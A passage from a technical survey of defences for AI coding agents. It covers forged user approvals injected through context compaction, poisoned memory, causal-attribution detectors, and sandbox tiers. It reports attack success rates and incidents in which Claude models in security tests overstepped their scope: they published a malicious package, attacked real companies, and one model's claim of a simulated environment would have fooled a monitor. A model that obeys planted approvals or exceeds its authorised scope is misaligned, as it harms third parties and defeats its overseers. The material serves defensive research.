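The split is so clean that the format is almost certainly the cause. A separate test supports this: Pi's summarizer attributed the false approval to the user in 87% of cases when it had the forged label, and in 6% when the same words appeared without one. This wasn't a malfunction, because the summarizing model is meant to record what the user has approved.

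With the separate role field, Codex's summaries often still contained the planted words but attributed them to a document the agent had read. The harness can therefore keep useful information from the page without presenting it as an order from the developer.

### From a false memory to an action

An agent with a false approval in its memory doesn't always act on it. Dabirsiaghi gave Pi's summaries to a fresh agent and varied the length of the original conversation. A further test at two of those lengths used a real approval from the user.

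| Length in tokens | False approval credited to the user | Agent ran the command | Agent ran it after a real approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,400 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| About 26,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| About 112,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Not tested |
| About 263,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The false attribution survived at every length, and in other trials up to about 908,000 tokens. The agent acted on it less often after long conversations, probably because the approval became one line among many in a summary. The agent treated a real approval the same way, so it hadn't detected the forgery. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only five trials.

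Dabirsiaghi staged most of this by writing the conversations, calling the summarizer directly, and passing the result to a minimal agent with one command tool and no approval prompts or sandbox. The harnesses' summarizing instructions, the models, and the commands were real, and the commands ran in a disposable container. All the agents that ran the command used OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarize the poisoned conversation in 10 of 18 attempts.

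One experiment used the complete Pi program. A scripted user worked through an ordinary session, the agent fetched a setup guide containing a forged line from the attacker's server, and the user triggered compaction by hand. Before compaction, the agent inspected the setup command and declined to run it. Afterwards, it ran the command in 3 of 6 sessions. In matching sessions without the forged line, it did so in 0 of 5, excluding a sixth in which it ran the command before any compaction. If the forged line had no effect, all three runs would still occur in the sessions that included it about 12% of the time, so this experiment is suggestive by itself and convincing mainly alongside the staged experiments.

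In one of the three sessions, the summary kept the agent's security concerns about the command but added that the user had now approved it. Keeping the agent's own refusal in the record seems to matter a great deal. When Dabirsiaghi built conversations that included a thorough, sceptical inspection of the command, the agent ran it in only 1 of 40 trials with forged text. What the command does also matters. In live tests, the agent never ran a command that would have stolen credentials, even when its summary recorded an approval.

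A sandbox could stop the attack without any record of who said what. Codex's default settings block network access for commands, so the download in this experiment would have failed even if the model had treated the approval as genuine.

### Repairing the summary

The most direct repair is to keep roles in their own field. A harness that has to flatten messages can instead escape any text in tool output that matches a label, so that it no longer looks like one. Dabirsiaghi expects this to lower the success rate to that of unlabelled text. Telling the summarizing model to ignore instructions in the history is much less effective. When Dabirsiaghi added Gemini CLI's version of this instruction to flattened conversations, at least 46% of the false approvals still got through with every model.

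A harness can also check the finished summary, because it still holds the user's real messages:

1. It finds each statement that the summary attributes to the user.
2. It measures how closely the statement resembles the user's messages and how closely it resembles untrusted text.
3. If the untrusted text is the closer match by more than a set margin, it marks the statement as having no known source.

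At the recommended margin, this check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly demoted 2% of the legitimate statements. A smaller margin caught 82% but demoted 9%. Requiring an exact match with the user's words caught nearly all the false attributions, but it demoted at least 72% of legitimate statements because good summaries paraphrase. The 2% figure comes from only four clean conversations, and nobody has tested the check against an attacker who imitates the user's wording. Because the check misses nearly a quarter of the false attributions at the recommended margin, it is a useful backup for correct formatting but a poor replacement for it.

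Correct roles also don't determine the summary's integrity label. The summary is labelled like any other model output, so if the conversation included the web page, the whole summary is untrusted, even the part that restates the developer's request. A harness that starts the shortened conversation as trusted erases the untrusted label. It can preserve some of this information by copying the developer's messages word for word, with their trusted label, and keeping the summary of everything else in a separate variable, as FIDES does with tool results.

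### Memory and messages between agents

Many agents save notes that later sessions can load, such as a project's build steps or the user's preferences. A note that the agent took from the web page may look exactly like one the developer dictated. Dabirsiaghi cites two studies of agents with a dedicated memory, in which poisoned notes led to harmful tool use in 60–89% of cases in one and 85.9% in the other. Such a memory at least offers a natural point for checks, because the agent chooses what to save, whereas compaction has to process the entire conversation. But notes can last much longer than summaries, and in Dabirsiaghi's tests, planted text that entered the first summary survived four more rounds of compaction in every chain.

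Messages between agents can similarly make text seem more authoritative. When a main agent gives a helper a task, the harness commonly delivers it in the role used for a person's request. If the main agent has copied a sentence from the web page into the task, the helper receives the attacker's words as an instruction from its user. The message should carry the label of the main agent's whole context, and the helper's answer should carry the label of the helper's context. A role field can't replace these labels because it identifies only the latest sender.

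Little evidence exists yet on how well real systems preserve labels through memory and delegation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists both among the open problems. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets it catalogues tests the complete chain of provenance, and the survey found few systems that report protecting their records from tampering.

For a label to survive storage, the harness has to save more than the word "untrusted". A note that the time-zone package needs an upgrade would need roughly these fields:

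| Stored beside the note | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | The web page from step 3 | The note passes for the developer's instruction |
| Integrity label and permitted readers | Untrusted, readable by anyone | The next session treats the note as trusted, or leaks a private one |
| Fingerprint of the exact text | A cryptographic hash | Someone edits the note and keeps its old label |
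| Inputs behind it | The page and the test output | A merged or reworded note loses the label |
| Any endorsement, with its purpose | Accepted for installing this one package | The approval spreads to other uses |

The harness should keep these fields where the agent can't change them, or sign them with a key the agent can't use. It also has to read them before it adds the note to a prompt, because a label can't protect the context if it arrives after the model has read the note.

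A team that adopts labels in an existing project starts with years of unlabeled files. Treating them all as untrusted would put nearly every command in the strict tier. The team could instead endorse one reviewed commit as a starting point and have the harness label each later change. A commit can serve this purpose because its identifier depends on the exact contents of its files.

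## Can the cause of an action be inferred afterwards, and does cause show permission?

A harness's log can show that the model read the web page before it wrote the setup script, but not whether the page changed the script. Causal attribution tests this by removing the page and checking whether the model still writes the same script. A reliable method would let a harness ignore the many pages that had no effect and apply its strict limits only to code that outside text had shaped. It would not establish whether the user had permitted the action.

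### Measuring support for an action

A language model assigns a probability to each action it could take next. To measure how much a piece of text contributed to an action, one can remove the text and recalculate the probability. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use this to defend agents against injections. If C is the whole context, Y is the action the agent has proposed and X is one part of the context, then X's support for the action is

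Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

CausalArmor divides this by the number of tokens in Y, so that long and short actions are comparable. It then compares the support from the user's request, Δ_U, with the support from each tool result, Δ_S, and flags a tool result if

Δ_S > Δ_U − τ

The operator chooses the margin τ. At the default of 0, CausalArmor flags any tool result that supports the action more than the user's request does. At a higher margin, it flags more tool results.

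Suppose the model gives the setup script an average log-probability of −0.4 per token. Removing only the developer's request lowers the average to −0.9, and removing only the web page lowers it to −2.1. Then Δ_U = 0.5 and Δ_S = 1.7, so CausalArmor flags the page.

The whole procedure applies only to consequential actions, such as running code or sending a message:

1. The harness pauses the action. A small model scores it with the full context, without the user's request, and without each tool result in turn.
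2. If no tool result is flagged, the action runs.
3. Otherwise, another model rewrites the flagged results, removing instructions and keeping facts.
4. The harness blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after the earliest flagged result, because that reasoning may repeat the injected instruction.
5. The agent chooses again, and the harness runs the new action without a second check.

CausalArmor uses the small model as a stand-in for the agent's own model because commercial providers typically don't reveal the probabilities that the calculation needs. It measures what influences the stand-in (Gemma 3 12B in the main tests) and assumes that the agent's model reacts similarly. This assumption seems to hold reasonably well for detecting attacks, although smaller stand-ins missed more of them.

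With CausalArmor, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.29% of the time on average, or 1.75% if the harness left the agent's reasoning in place. In DoomArena, a harder benchmark, a second model reads the conversation and adapts its attacks. CausalArmor cut successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro there from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent completed 71.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 73.6%, and took 38% longer.

Kim and colleagues also derive a bound on the risk. For a task with T steps and M possible malicious actions,

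P(at least one malicious action) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

Here β is the model's preference for the right action once the untrusted text is gone, and γ is the extra preference that remains after the rewriting. Both are differences in log-probability. With 20 steps and five malicious actions, β + γ would have to be at least 9.2 to keep the risk below 1%. The researchers assume that β and γ are both positive and give indirect evidence for this, but they don't measure either value. The formula therefore describes what a good rewriting step would achieve, but doesn't establish how safe a particular agent is.

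Removing one text at a time has a known weakness. If the project's README and the web page contain the same installation command, removing either one changes little, because the model can still copy the command from the other. An attacker could exploit this by spreading an instruction over several sources. The researchers acknowledge this but think it would be difficult in practice, because most of the persuasion usually has to come from one passage.

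### Weakening the commands and keeping the facts

Removing a page also removes its facts. If the agent needs a version number from the page, its command will change when the page disappears, whether or not anyone has planted an instruction. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, therefore rewrite outside text instead of removing it, then check whether the proposed action survives:

1. The agent reads the original text and proposes a tool call.
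2. A model rewrites every tool result. It turns structured data into ordinary prose, and it turns "you should run this script" into a statement that the text recommends running the script. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one step makes another necessary.
3. The agent's own model receives the user's request, the actions the agent has really taken and the rewritten results, and proposes the next call again. Reusing the real actions stops small differences between the two runs from building up.
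4. If the second run contains no call to the same tool, the harness blocks the original call. If it contains an identical call, the harness executes the original.
5. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's request.

A blocked call returns an empty result and a warning, and the agent carries on with the task.

On AgentDojo, none of four standard attacks succeeded against AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. AttriGuard completed 67.4% of ordinary tasks with Gemini and 54.4% with Llama, while CaMeL completed 38.0% and 37.0%. Tasks took nearly three times as long with AttriGuard as with no defence. He et al. then ran an automated attacker that knew how the defence worked and could try 200 times on each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama. Three other defences, which had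 stopped nearly all the standard attacks on Gemini, failed in 30% to 82% of the same cases.

These results may not carry over to a coding agent, because no tool in AgentDojo runs code. A coding agent does much of its work through one shell tool, so the second run will usually call the same tool, but two versions of a script will rarely be identical. The model in step 5 would then make most of the decisions, and the quality of the defence would depend on how well that model interprets the request.

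AgentSentry, another defence from 2026, tracks how outside text influences the agent over the course of a task instead of testing each action separately. It looks for the point where that text took control of the agent, then cleans the context so the agent can continue.

### Reconstructing influence from a log

CausalArmor and AttriGuard both intervene before an action. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the work is finished. It looks for three kinds of flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action:

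| Kind of flow | What happens | In the date-library task |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit content | Material from the source appears in the action, perhaps reworded | The setup script contains the page's installation commands |
| Implicit control | The source changes which action the agent takes, but none of its text appears there | The page leads the agent to run the team's own deployment script |
| Delayed reuse | Material passes through memory or a later session | The agent saves the page's advice and follows it next week |

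NeuroTaint first builds a graph of which results could have reached which actions, and saves it between sessions. For each sensitive action, it then looks for signs of copying, from exact matches to passages with a similar meaning. If it finds none, it gives a language model the original history and a counterfactual version in which neutral text replaces the source, and the model predicts whether the agent would still have made the call.

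NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent, so its answer is a judge model's prediction of what the agent's model would have done. The confidence score is the judge's own estimate. The judge's input also includes the original history, with any planted text, which might affect its answer. AttriGuard's second run is better evidence because it shows what the agent's model does with the altered text.

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 in each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source is meant to affect the sensitive action, while in the rest both may appear without that connection. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and compared NeuroTaint with a detector modelled on FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking planner.

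| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES-style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Implicit control | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other real flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow, but source and action share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, and the model already knew the answer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
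| Other scenarios with no flow | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of its 13 misses, rewording or delay had left little resemblance between the source and the action. The other three involved implicit control, where the judge had to detect a change that left no text behind.

The false alarms are more worrying for software work. NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the action merely shared a topic, and a package's documentation and the code that uses the package nearly always share a topic. If the model already knew how to upgrade the time-zone package, its command would resemble the one on the page whether or not it had used the page. The false-alarm rate on TaintBench may also be lower than it would be in real use. The researchers required a similarity of 0.95 in what they call safe-control policies, compared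 with 0.60 for ordinary comparisons, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which cases were safe.

With stronger agents, NeuroTaint found a smaller share of the intended flows:

| Agent's model | Share of flagged scenarios that were real flows | Share of intended flows found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9% | 54.7% |

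Much of this decline probably comes from Claude ignoring the planted text, which is good news. Each scenario is labelled by its design rather than by what happened in a particular run, so NeuroTaint is scored as missing a flow even when none occurred. The published figures don't separate these cases from real detection failures. Separating them would require labelling each run by what the agent did.

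### Why the FIDES-style score is not an attack rate

The FIDES-style detector found only 108 of the 200 flows, but that does not mean FIDES lets nearly half of all attacks through. Under its trusted-action policy, FIDES refuses a consequential call whenever the context is untrusted, whether or not the untrusted text affected the call. If a poisoned search result in the context leads an agent to upload its research notes, FIDES would refuse the upload, even though a detector looking for a path between two tools might find nothing.

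The detector also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. It seems more likely that it failed to recognise those frameworks' tools than that it made 40 separate errors. Many of its 106 false alarms came from runs that contained both an untrusted source and a sensitive action, which a cautious label system should flag.

The low score on flows between sessions points to a real problem, but a harness can fix it by saving its labels, without inferring causes.

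### Longer tasks

Most of these tests involve short tasks, which have few possible causes to choose from. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,351 records of agents at work. In each record, a language model marked the part that was the main cause of a chosen action, and people reviewed the annotations. The researchers tested two simple methods of finding that cause. One removes each part in turn, as CausalArmor does. The other adds the parts in order and measures how much each one raises the probability of the action. The table shows how often each method ranked the marked cause first.

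| Actions | Removing one part | Adding parts in order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions, AgentDojo | 37.2% | 62.1% |
| Unsafe actions, AgentDojo | 60.2% | 35.1% |
| Unsafe actions, Agent3Sigma Stage (multi-turn conversations) | 59.7% | 31.2% |

Removal did fairly well on unsafe actions but still ranked the wrong part first about 40% of the time. It was usually wrong on ordinary actions. This may be because agents restate the user's request in their own plans, so removing the request changes little. That would be a problem for CausalArmor, which relies on the request providing the most support for legitimate actions. CausalArmor's task is easier than these rankings suggest, though, because it compares the request only with tool results, not with the agent's own messages. Chen and colleagues didn't test CausalArmor or AttriGuard.

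The tasks were also short by the standards of a coding agent. The records averaged between 7 and 22 parts, depending on the source, and the longest had 97. The main cause typically came only two to four parts before the action. A single request to Codex can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the same methods would probably do worse on a large software job than they did on these tasks.

Looking for one main cause may be a mistake. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while an earlier message explains which reservation number it used. In the date-library task, the failing test could explain why the agent upgraded the package, and the web page could explain why it chose that version.

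Liu and colleagues therefore attach a question to each action, such as "Which policy governed this?", and look for the source that answers it. On 1,041 such questions, removing one part of the record at a time ranked the right source first in 32–45% of cases, depending on the small model that did the scoring. Their best system, which combines three small models, reached 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the whole record and the question, reached 60.4%. These rates are high enough to help an investigator decide where to start reading, but much too low for a harness to rely on when granting access automatically.

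### The payment to Alice

Even perfect attribution might not show whether an action was permitted. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, and the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's result has to influence the payment, but the user chose Alice and the tool only supplied her account number. If an attacker plants text that redirects the money to Mallory, that text also influences the payment, but without the user's permission.

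Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested whether attribution can tell these situations apart. They built 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace, and made one harmless and one harmful change to each. The harmless change moved a required value, such as Alice's account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, so the agent still made the same payment. The harmful change kept the same tool but changed what the action did, for instance by paying Mallory instead of Alice.

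They scored each action with a version of CausalArmor's comparison, which they rebuilt from the published description because the code wasn't available. A lower score means the action had more support from outside text relative to the user, which makes it look more like an attack.

| Change | Average change in score, Llama 3.3 70B | Average change in score, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| A tool supplies the value instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
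| The action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |

The harmless change made all 24 actions look more like attacks, with both models. On average, it moved the score about twice as far as the harmful change did.

The formula makes this almost inevitable. If the user types the account number, the model can copy it from the request. If the number appears only in the banking tool's result, removing that result means the model has to guess the digits, and the probability of the correct payment falls sharply. The tool's support, Δ_S, is then large because the payment requires the number, even though the tool did not influence the choice of recipient. Ahad and colleagues traced over 96% of the shift to the value they had moved.

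Unauthorised actions scored worse than authorised ones on average, but no threshold separated the two cleanly. With the default margin of 0, moving the value to a tool turned an allowed action into a flagged one in 20 of 24 cases with Llama and 18 of 24 with Gemma. A threshold loose enough to flag no authorised action caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

The problem also occurs in ordinary tasks, because agents often have to look things up. In a small set of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the user's request provided the most support for 75% of consequential actions when the user had supplied the necessary value, but for only 17% when the agent had to find it. The same would happen if the developer asked for "the release that fixes the date bug" and the agent found the release number on the web page.

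### What AttriGuard blocked

AttriGuard keeps the facts in outside text, so it should do better here. Ahad and colleagues ran it ten times on each authorised action and ten times on each unauthorised one:

| Result | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 240 | 240 |
| Allowed because the second run made an identical call | 70 | 138 |
| Sent to the judge | 169 | 101 |
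| Blocked by the judge | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones. But fewer unauthorised actions reached it, because the second run often proposed the same unauthorised action and AttriGuard then allowed it automatically. The researchers couldn't establish why the second run repeated these actions.

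Overall, AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions 10.8 percentage points less often than authorised ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 36.3 points less often to 14.6 points more often. So the test doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often, but it also doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks unauthorised actions more often, as a check on permission should.

A third defence, AgentWatcher, uses a model to apply written rules to the text that influenced the action. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 48 actions. That may be a reasonable precaution, but it would let an attacker stop the payment to Alice by mentioning someone else.

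### How far the objection goes

The experiment used cases built to isolate one effect, so it doesn't show how often that effect causes trouble in practice. The researchers also supplied the unauthorised actions that they scored, and a real agent might never have proposed some of them.

Supporters of attribution can also say that a flagged action can still go ahead. When CausalArmor flags the banking tool's result, it removes instructions and keeps facts, so the account number should survive and the agent can still pay Alice. The flag would then delay the payment rather than prevent it. In the rebuilt version, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered the cleaning step, which took about 2.4 seconds each time. Ahad and colleagues didn't find that this made ordinary tasks fail.

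The best reply comes from He and colleagues, who distinguish between supplying information and taking control. A user might ask an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The request allows the page to determine which of them gets the email, but not to add Carol as a recipient. Good attribution would ignore the first kind of influence and detect the second. On this view, causes are still relevant, and the payment to Alice shows only that simple removal is too crude a test.

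Complete runs give this reply some support. Ahad and colleagues let agents finish 14 tasks, five times each, with a conflicting instruction planted in the material they read. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The researchers had predicted that AttriGuard would prevent more of the authorised outcomes when the outside text conflicted with the request, but the authorised outcome occurred more often with AttriGuard (47 of 70 runs) than without it (38 of 70), a difference small enough to be chance.

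In 12 of the 13 runs in which AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to achieve what the user had asked for, but in all nine runs in which it blocked an authorised action, the user did not get that result. The tested version also had a flaw that let some calls skip the check after an earlier block. Of 168 consequential calls, 18 ran unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorised outcome.

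So a defence based on influence can prevent a good deal of harm, at least against a fixed attack like this one, without reliably showing whether an action was permitted. Judging whether a page had too much control over the agent requires working out what the user allowed. In AttriGuard, the judge does this by reading the user's request. Bouras and colleagues' harness fixes a list of permitted files and commands before the agent reads anything.

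A system could also use attribution to find suspicious actions and then decide separately whether to block them. Cai and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, review the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged. It dismissed all 16 false alarms and blocked 179 of the 187 real flows. But the scoring treated every real flow as something to block, so allowing a legitimate lookup would have counted as an error. The test therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer can recognise the payment to Alice.

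Analysing causes helps little when the user hands the decision over entirely. He and colleagues exclude such requests from their tests, such as an instruction to complete every item on a to-do list that an attacker can edit. They also exclude attacks that only change what the agent writes to the user. The two exclusions removed 62 of 944 attack cases. If the developer tells the agent to follow the installation steps on the web page, the setup script is a case of the first kind.

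If the developer only asks for a fix to the failing test, the page may supply a package name but not an instruction to upload login keys. AttriGuard has a good chance of catching the upload, but much less chance of catching a page that falsely states that a malicious package contains the fix. The rewriting would leave that sentence alone because it is already in the third person and gives no order, and installing the package would seem to fit the request. Preventing the installation would require a check on the package itself, such as comparing it with a list of approved packages.

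## When do different tiers for different origins beat one strict sandbox?

Every method of establishing origin makes mistakes, whether it labels data, follows files through the kernel or infers causes afterwards. A team therefore has to decide how far origin should affect containment. It could run all code in one strict sandbox or sort code into tiers by origin. It could also set limits by what the code can affect, such as which files it can change and where it can send data, whoever wrote it.

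In the date-library task, a team with one sandbox would run every command under the same limits. A team with origin tiers would give the first `pytest` run more access than the setup script. A team that set limits by effect would let the setup script download packages but block its access to the developer's keys, and would let both `pytest` runs read the project but not use the network.

### The case for one strict sandbox

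If every sandbox is equally strict, the harness can't put code in the wrong tier, and an attacker gains nothing by disguising where code came from. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on server clusters, recommends gVisor or a lightweight virtual machine for any agent that executes generated code. It also recommends a new sandbox for each session, so that one user's work can't contaminate another's.

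Some agents also make the origins harder to separate. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write one program to call all the tools they need, instead of calling them one at a time. This saves time and tokens, but results from outside tools go straight into running code. If the program fails, the model reads the error message and writes a new version, so an attacker who controls the message can influence the next program. If reading such a message counts as exposure to untrusted text, almost every program after the first failure has been exposed.

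The main objection to one strict sandbox is that agents may complete fewer tasks in it, as every model that Davidovich and colleagues tested did under strict limits. If model-written code were safe whenever nobody had injected anything, most of that loss would not improve security, and a team could reserve the strict tier for code that outside text had influenced.

### Model-written code with no attacker

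In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test required the model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and it wasn't told which systems it was allowed to attack. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, and no outsider directed any of the runs.

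Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three of the tested models did. Claude Mythos 5 found that the fictional company's setup instructions for developers called for a Python package that didn't exist. It opened an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

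Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed everything was simulated. The later assessment found that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in its incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. It behaved much as before unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of the scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

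Something similar happened in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

A harness that kept its strict tier for injected code would have run all of these attacks in its looser tier. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A network block also works without anyone judging the model's motives. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

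The incidents are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, because they occurred in tests that involved instructions to attack and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. When the company searched about 481 million transcripts, it found no other cases as severe, and it considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. A date-library script is therefore much more likely to contain an ordinary bug than an attack, but the absence of an injection is a poor reason to give model-written code an open network connection.

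### Trusted code with a dangerous dependency

One of the fifteen systems that ran the malicious package belonged to a security company. Its scanner routinely installed Python packages to check them for malware, and Anthropic thinks the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. When it installed this one, the hidden code sent out the company's credentials, which Claude then used to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

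Nobody had tampered with the scanner, so a label marking it as operator-written would have been correct. A harness that gave it generous limits because of that label would still have exposed the credentials. If the scanner had installed packages in a sandbox that held no credentials, the installation could not have exposed any.

Trusted code can also become dangerous through the data it reads. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code for particular jobs. If a skill works from a web page, whoever controls the page can change what the skill does without editing the skill itself. An attacker can also plant text that leads an agent to misuse a harmless skill that has wide permissions. Checking who wrote the skill prevents neither attack.

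A useful origin label for `pytest` would therefore have to cover the command, the project files, the installed packages, and any outside data the tests read.

### The case for tiers by origin

Origin matters most when safe and dangerous code need the same permission. The date library's release script needs the key that publishes new versions, and a malicious script would use that key for the same operation. Limits on what code can do can't allow one script and block the other, so the team has to decide whose code may use the key. Similarly, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from code from a fork.

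Skills have prompted some of the most explicit proposals for tiers. Jiang and colleagues suggest four:

1. The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
2. The agent reads the skill's instructions but can't act on them without separate approval.
3. The skill can act, but a person approves each action or a sandbox restricts it.
4. The skill acts without individual approvals, within limits set in advance.

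A skill moves up after behaving reliably and drops after a single violation. The researchers haven't tested this scheme, and an attacker could publish a skill that behaves well until it is promoted. Reputation is also easy to fake. Someone used 4,000 fake downloads to inflate the ranking of the most-downloaded skill on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and that skill had nine vulnerabilities. Security researchers also found 1,184 malicious skills there.

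Other proposals differ on how to set the level. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) calculates a trust score between 0 and 1 and converts it into one of four levels. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also has four levels, but the operator chooses one before the run and the software never raises it during a session. The paper rejects continuous scores because an agent might gain more permissions by arguing for them. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the skill ecosystem around the agent OpenClaw, adds that a single score doesn't show what it is based on, such as a known author, a review or observed behaviour. A level the operator fixes seems safer for choosing a sandbox because an attacker can't raise it gradually.

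A containment level also has to apply only to the exact contents it was assigned to. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that users currently approve a skill by its identity, so the approval still holds if an attacker later changes the skill's instructions.

Existing agents often use a skill's origin to loosen containment when they should use it to tighten containment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, examined eleven open-source agents and found 104 vulnerabilities through which a skill could cause harm. The agents' software used a skill's origin only to grant permissions, if it used it at all. For instance, OpenClaw has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without asking the user.

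When the researchers gave the agents the same text as an ordinary prompt, only 33 of the 104 attacks still worked. The researchers had refined each attack until it worked as a skill, which probably explains part of the drop. The result still suggests that the agents were more likely to follow the text when it was installed as a skill, even though a stranger had written it.

Even an honest review can't always justify looser limits. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill whose code sends an email. Two versions of the skill have identical code, but one has written instructions for the model to fill in a fixed template, while the other has instructions to copy a password into the message. The paper proves that if a review method gives both versions the same verdict, a gate that relies on it can't safely remove the checks on outgoing mail for either. The proof is simple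 and doesn't apply to a review that can tell the versions apart, but it rules out moving a skill to a looser tier just because its code passed inspection.

### The case for limits by effect

Limiting a command's effects works the same way against an attacker, a reckless model and a bad dependency. It can also block less legitimate work than one strict sandbox, because each command gets the access its job requires. *SkillGuard* (2026) does this for skills by adapting Android's permission system. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it may need, and the agent's software checks the skill's actions against that list.

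PACE, the system that Li and colleagues built, allows a direct comparison between limits by origin and limits by effect. It examines each tool call just before the call runs and applies two checks:

- The provenance check follows recorded data and proposes blocking an unsafe call that untrusted or secret data could reach.
- The authority check lists the call's effects, such as sending money to a particular account, and compares them with permissions derived from the user's request.

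The researchers switched these checks on and off in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, using the open model Qwen-3.8-27B:

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Provenance only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Authority only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
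| Both | 0% | 65.2% | 1.7% | 36.7% |

The provenance check stopped the attacks by intervening in most calls, an extreme case of label creep. On AgentDyn, it proposed an intervention in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls (88%). The authority check stopped almost as many attacks and let the agent do far more work.

Adding the provenance check to the authority check changed almost nothing, partly because the tested design lets the authority check restore calls that the provenance check blocked. The results show that provenance alone was a poor basis for refusing calls, but they don't show that it is useless.

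Li and colleagues also had an automated attacker adapt to the complete system in 30 cases, each requiring something the user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 21 cases against an unprotected agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%.

PACE would be difficult to apply directly to a coding agent because it requires a description of every tool's effects and blocks any call that lacks one. Arbitrary shell commands have no such description, so a coding agent would need a sandbox to restrict their effects as they run.

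Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock, their Linux sandbox, partly for this purpose. A harness can divide a job into stages connected by pipes, each with its own limits on files and network access. In their example, the first stage reads a private file and passes the text to a second stage that can't open the file's folder. An attacker who takes over the second stage gets only the text that came through the pipe.

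For the date library, one stage could download the new package without access to the project, and another could install it and run the tests without a network connection. A malicious package could then falsify the test results, but it couldn't send the developer's code anywhere. Sandlock starts so quickly that splitting the work adds little time.

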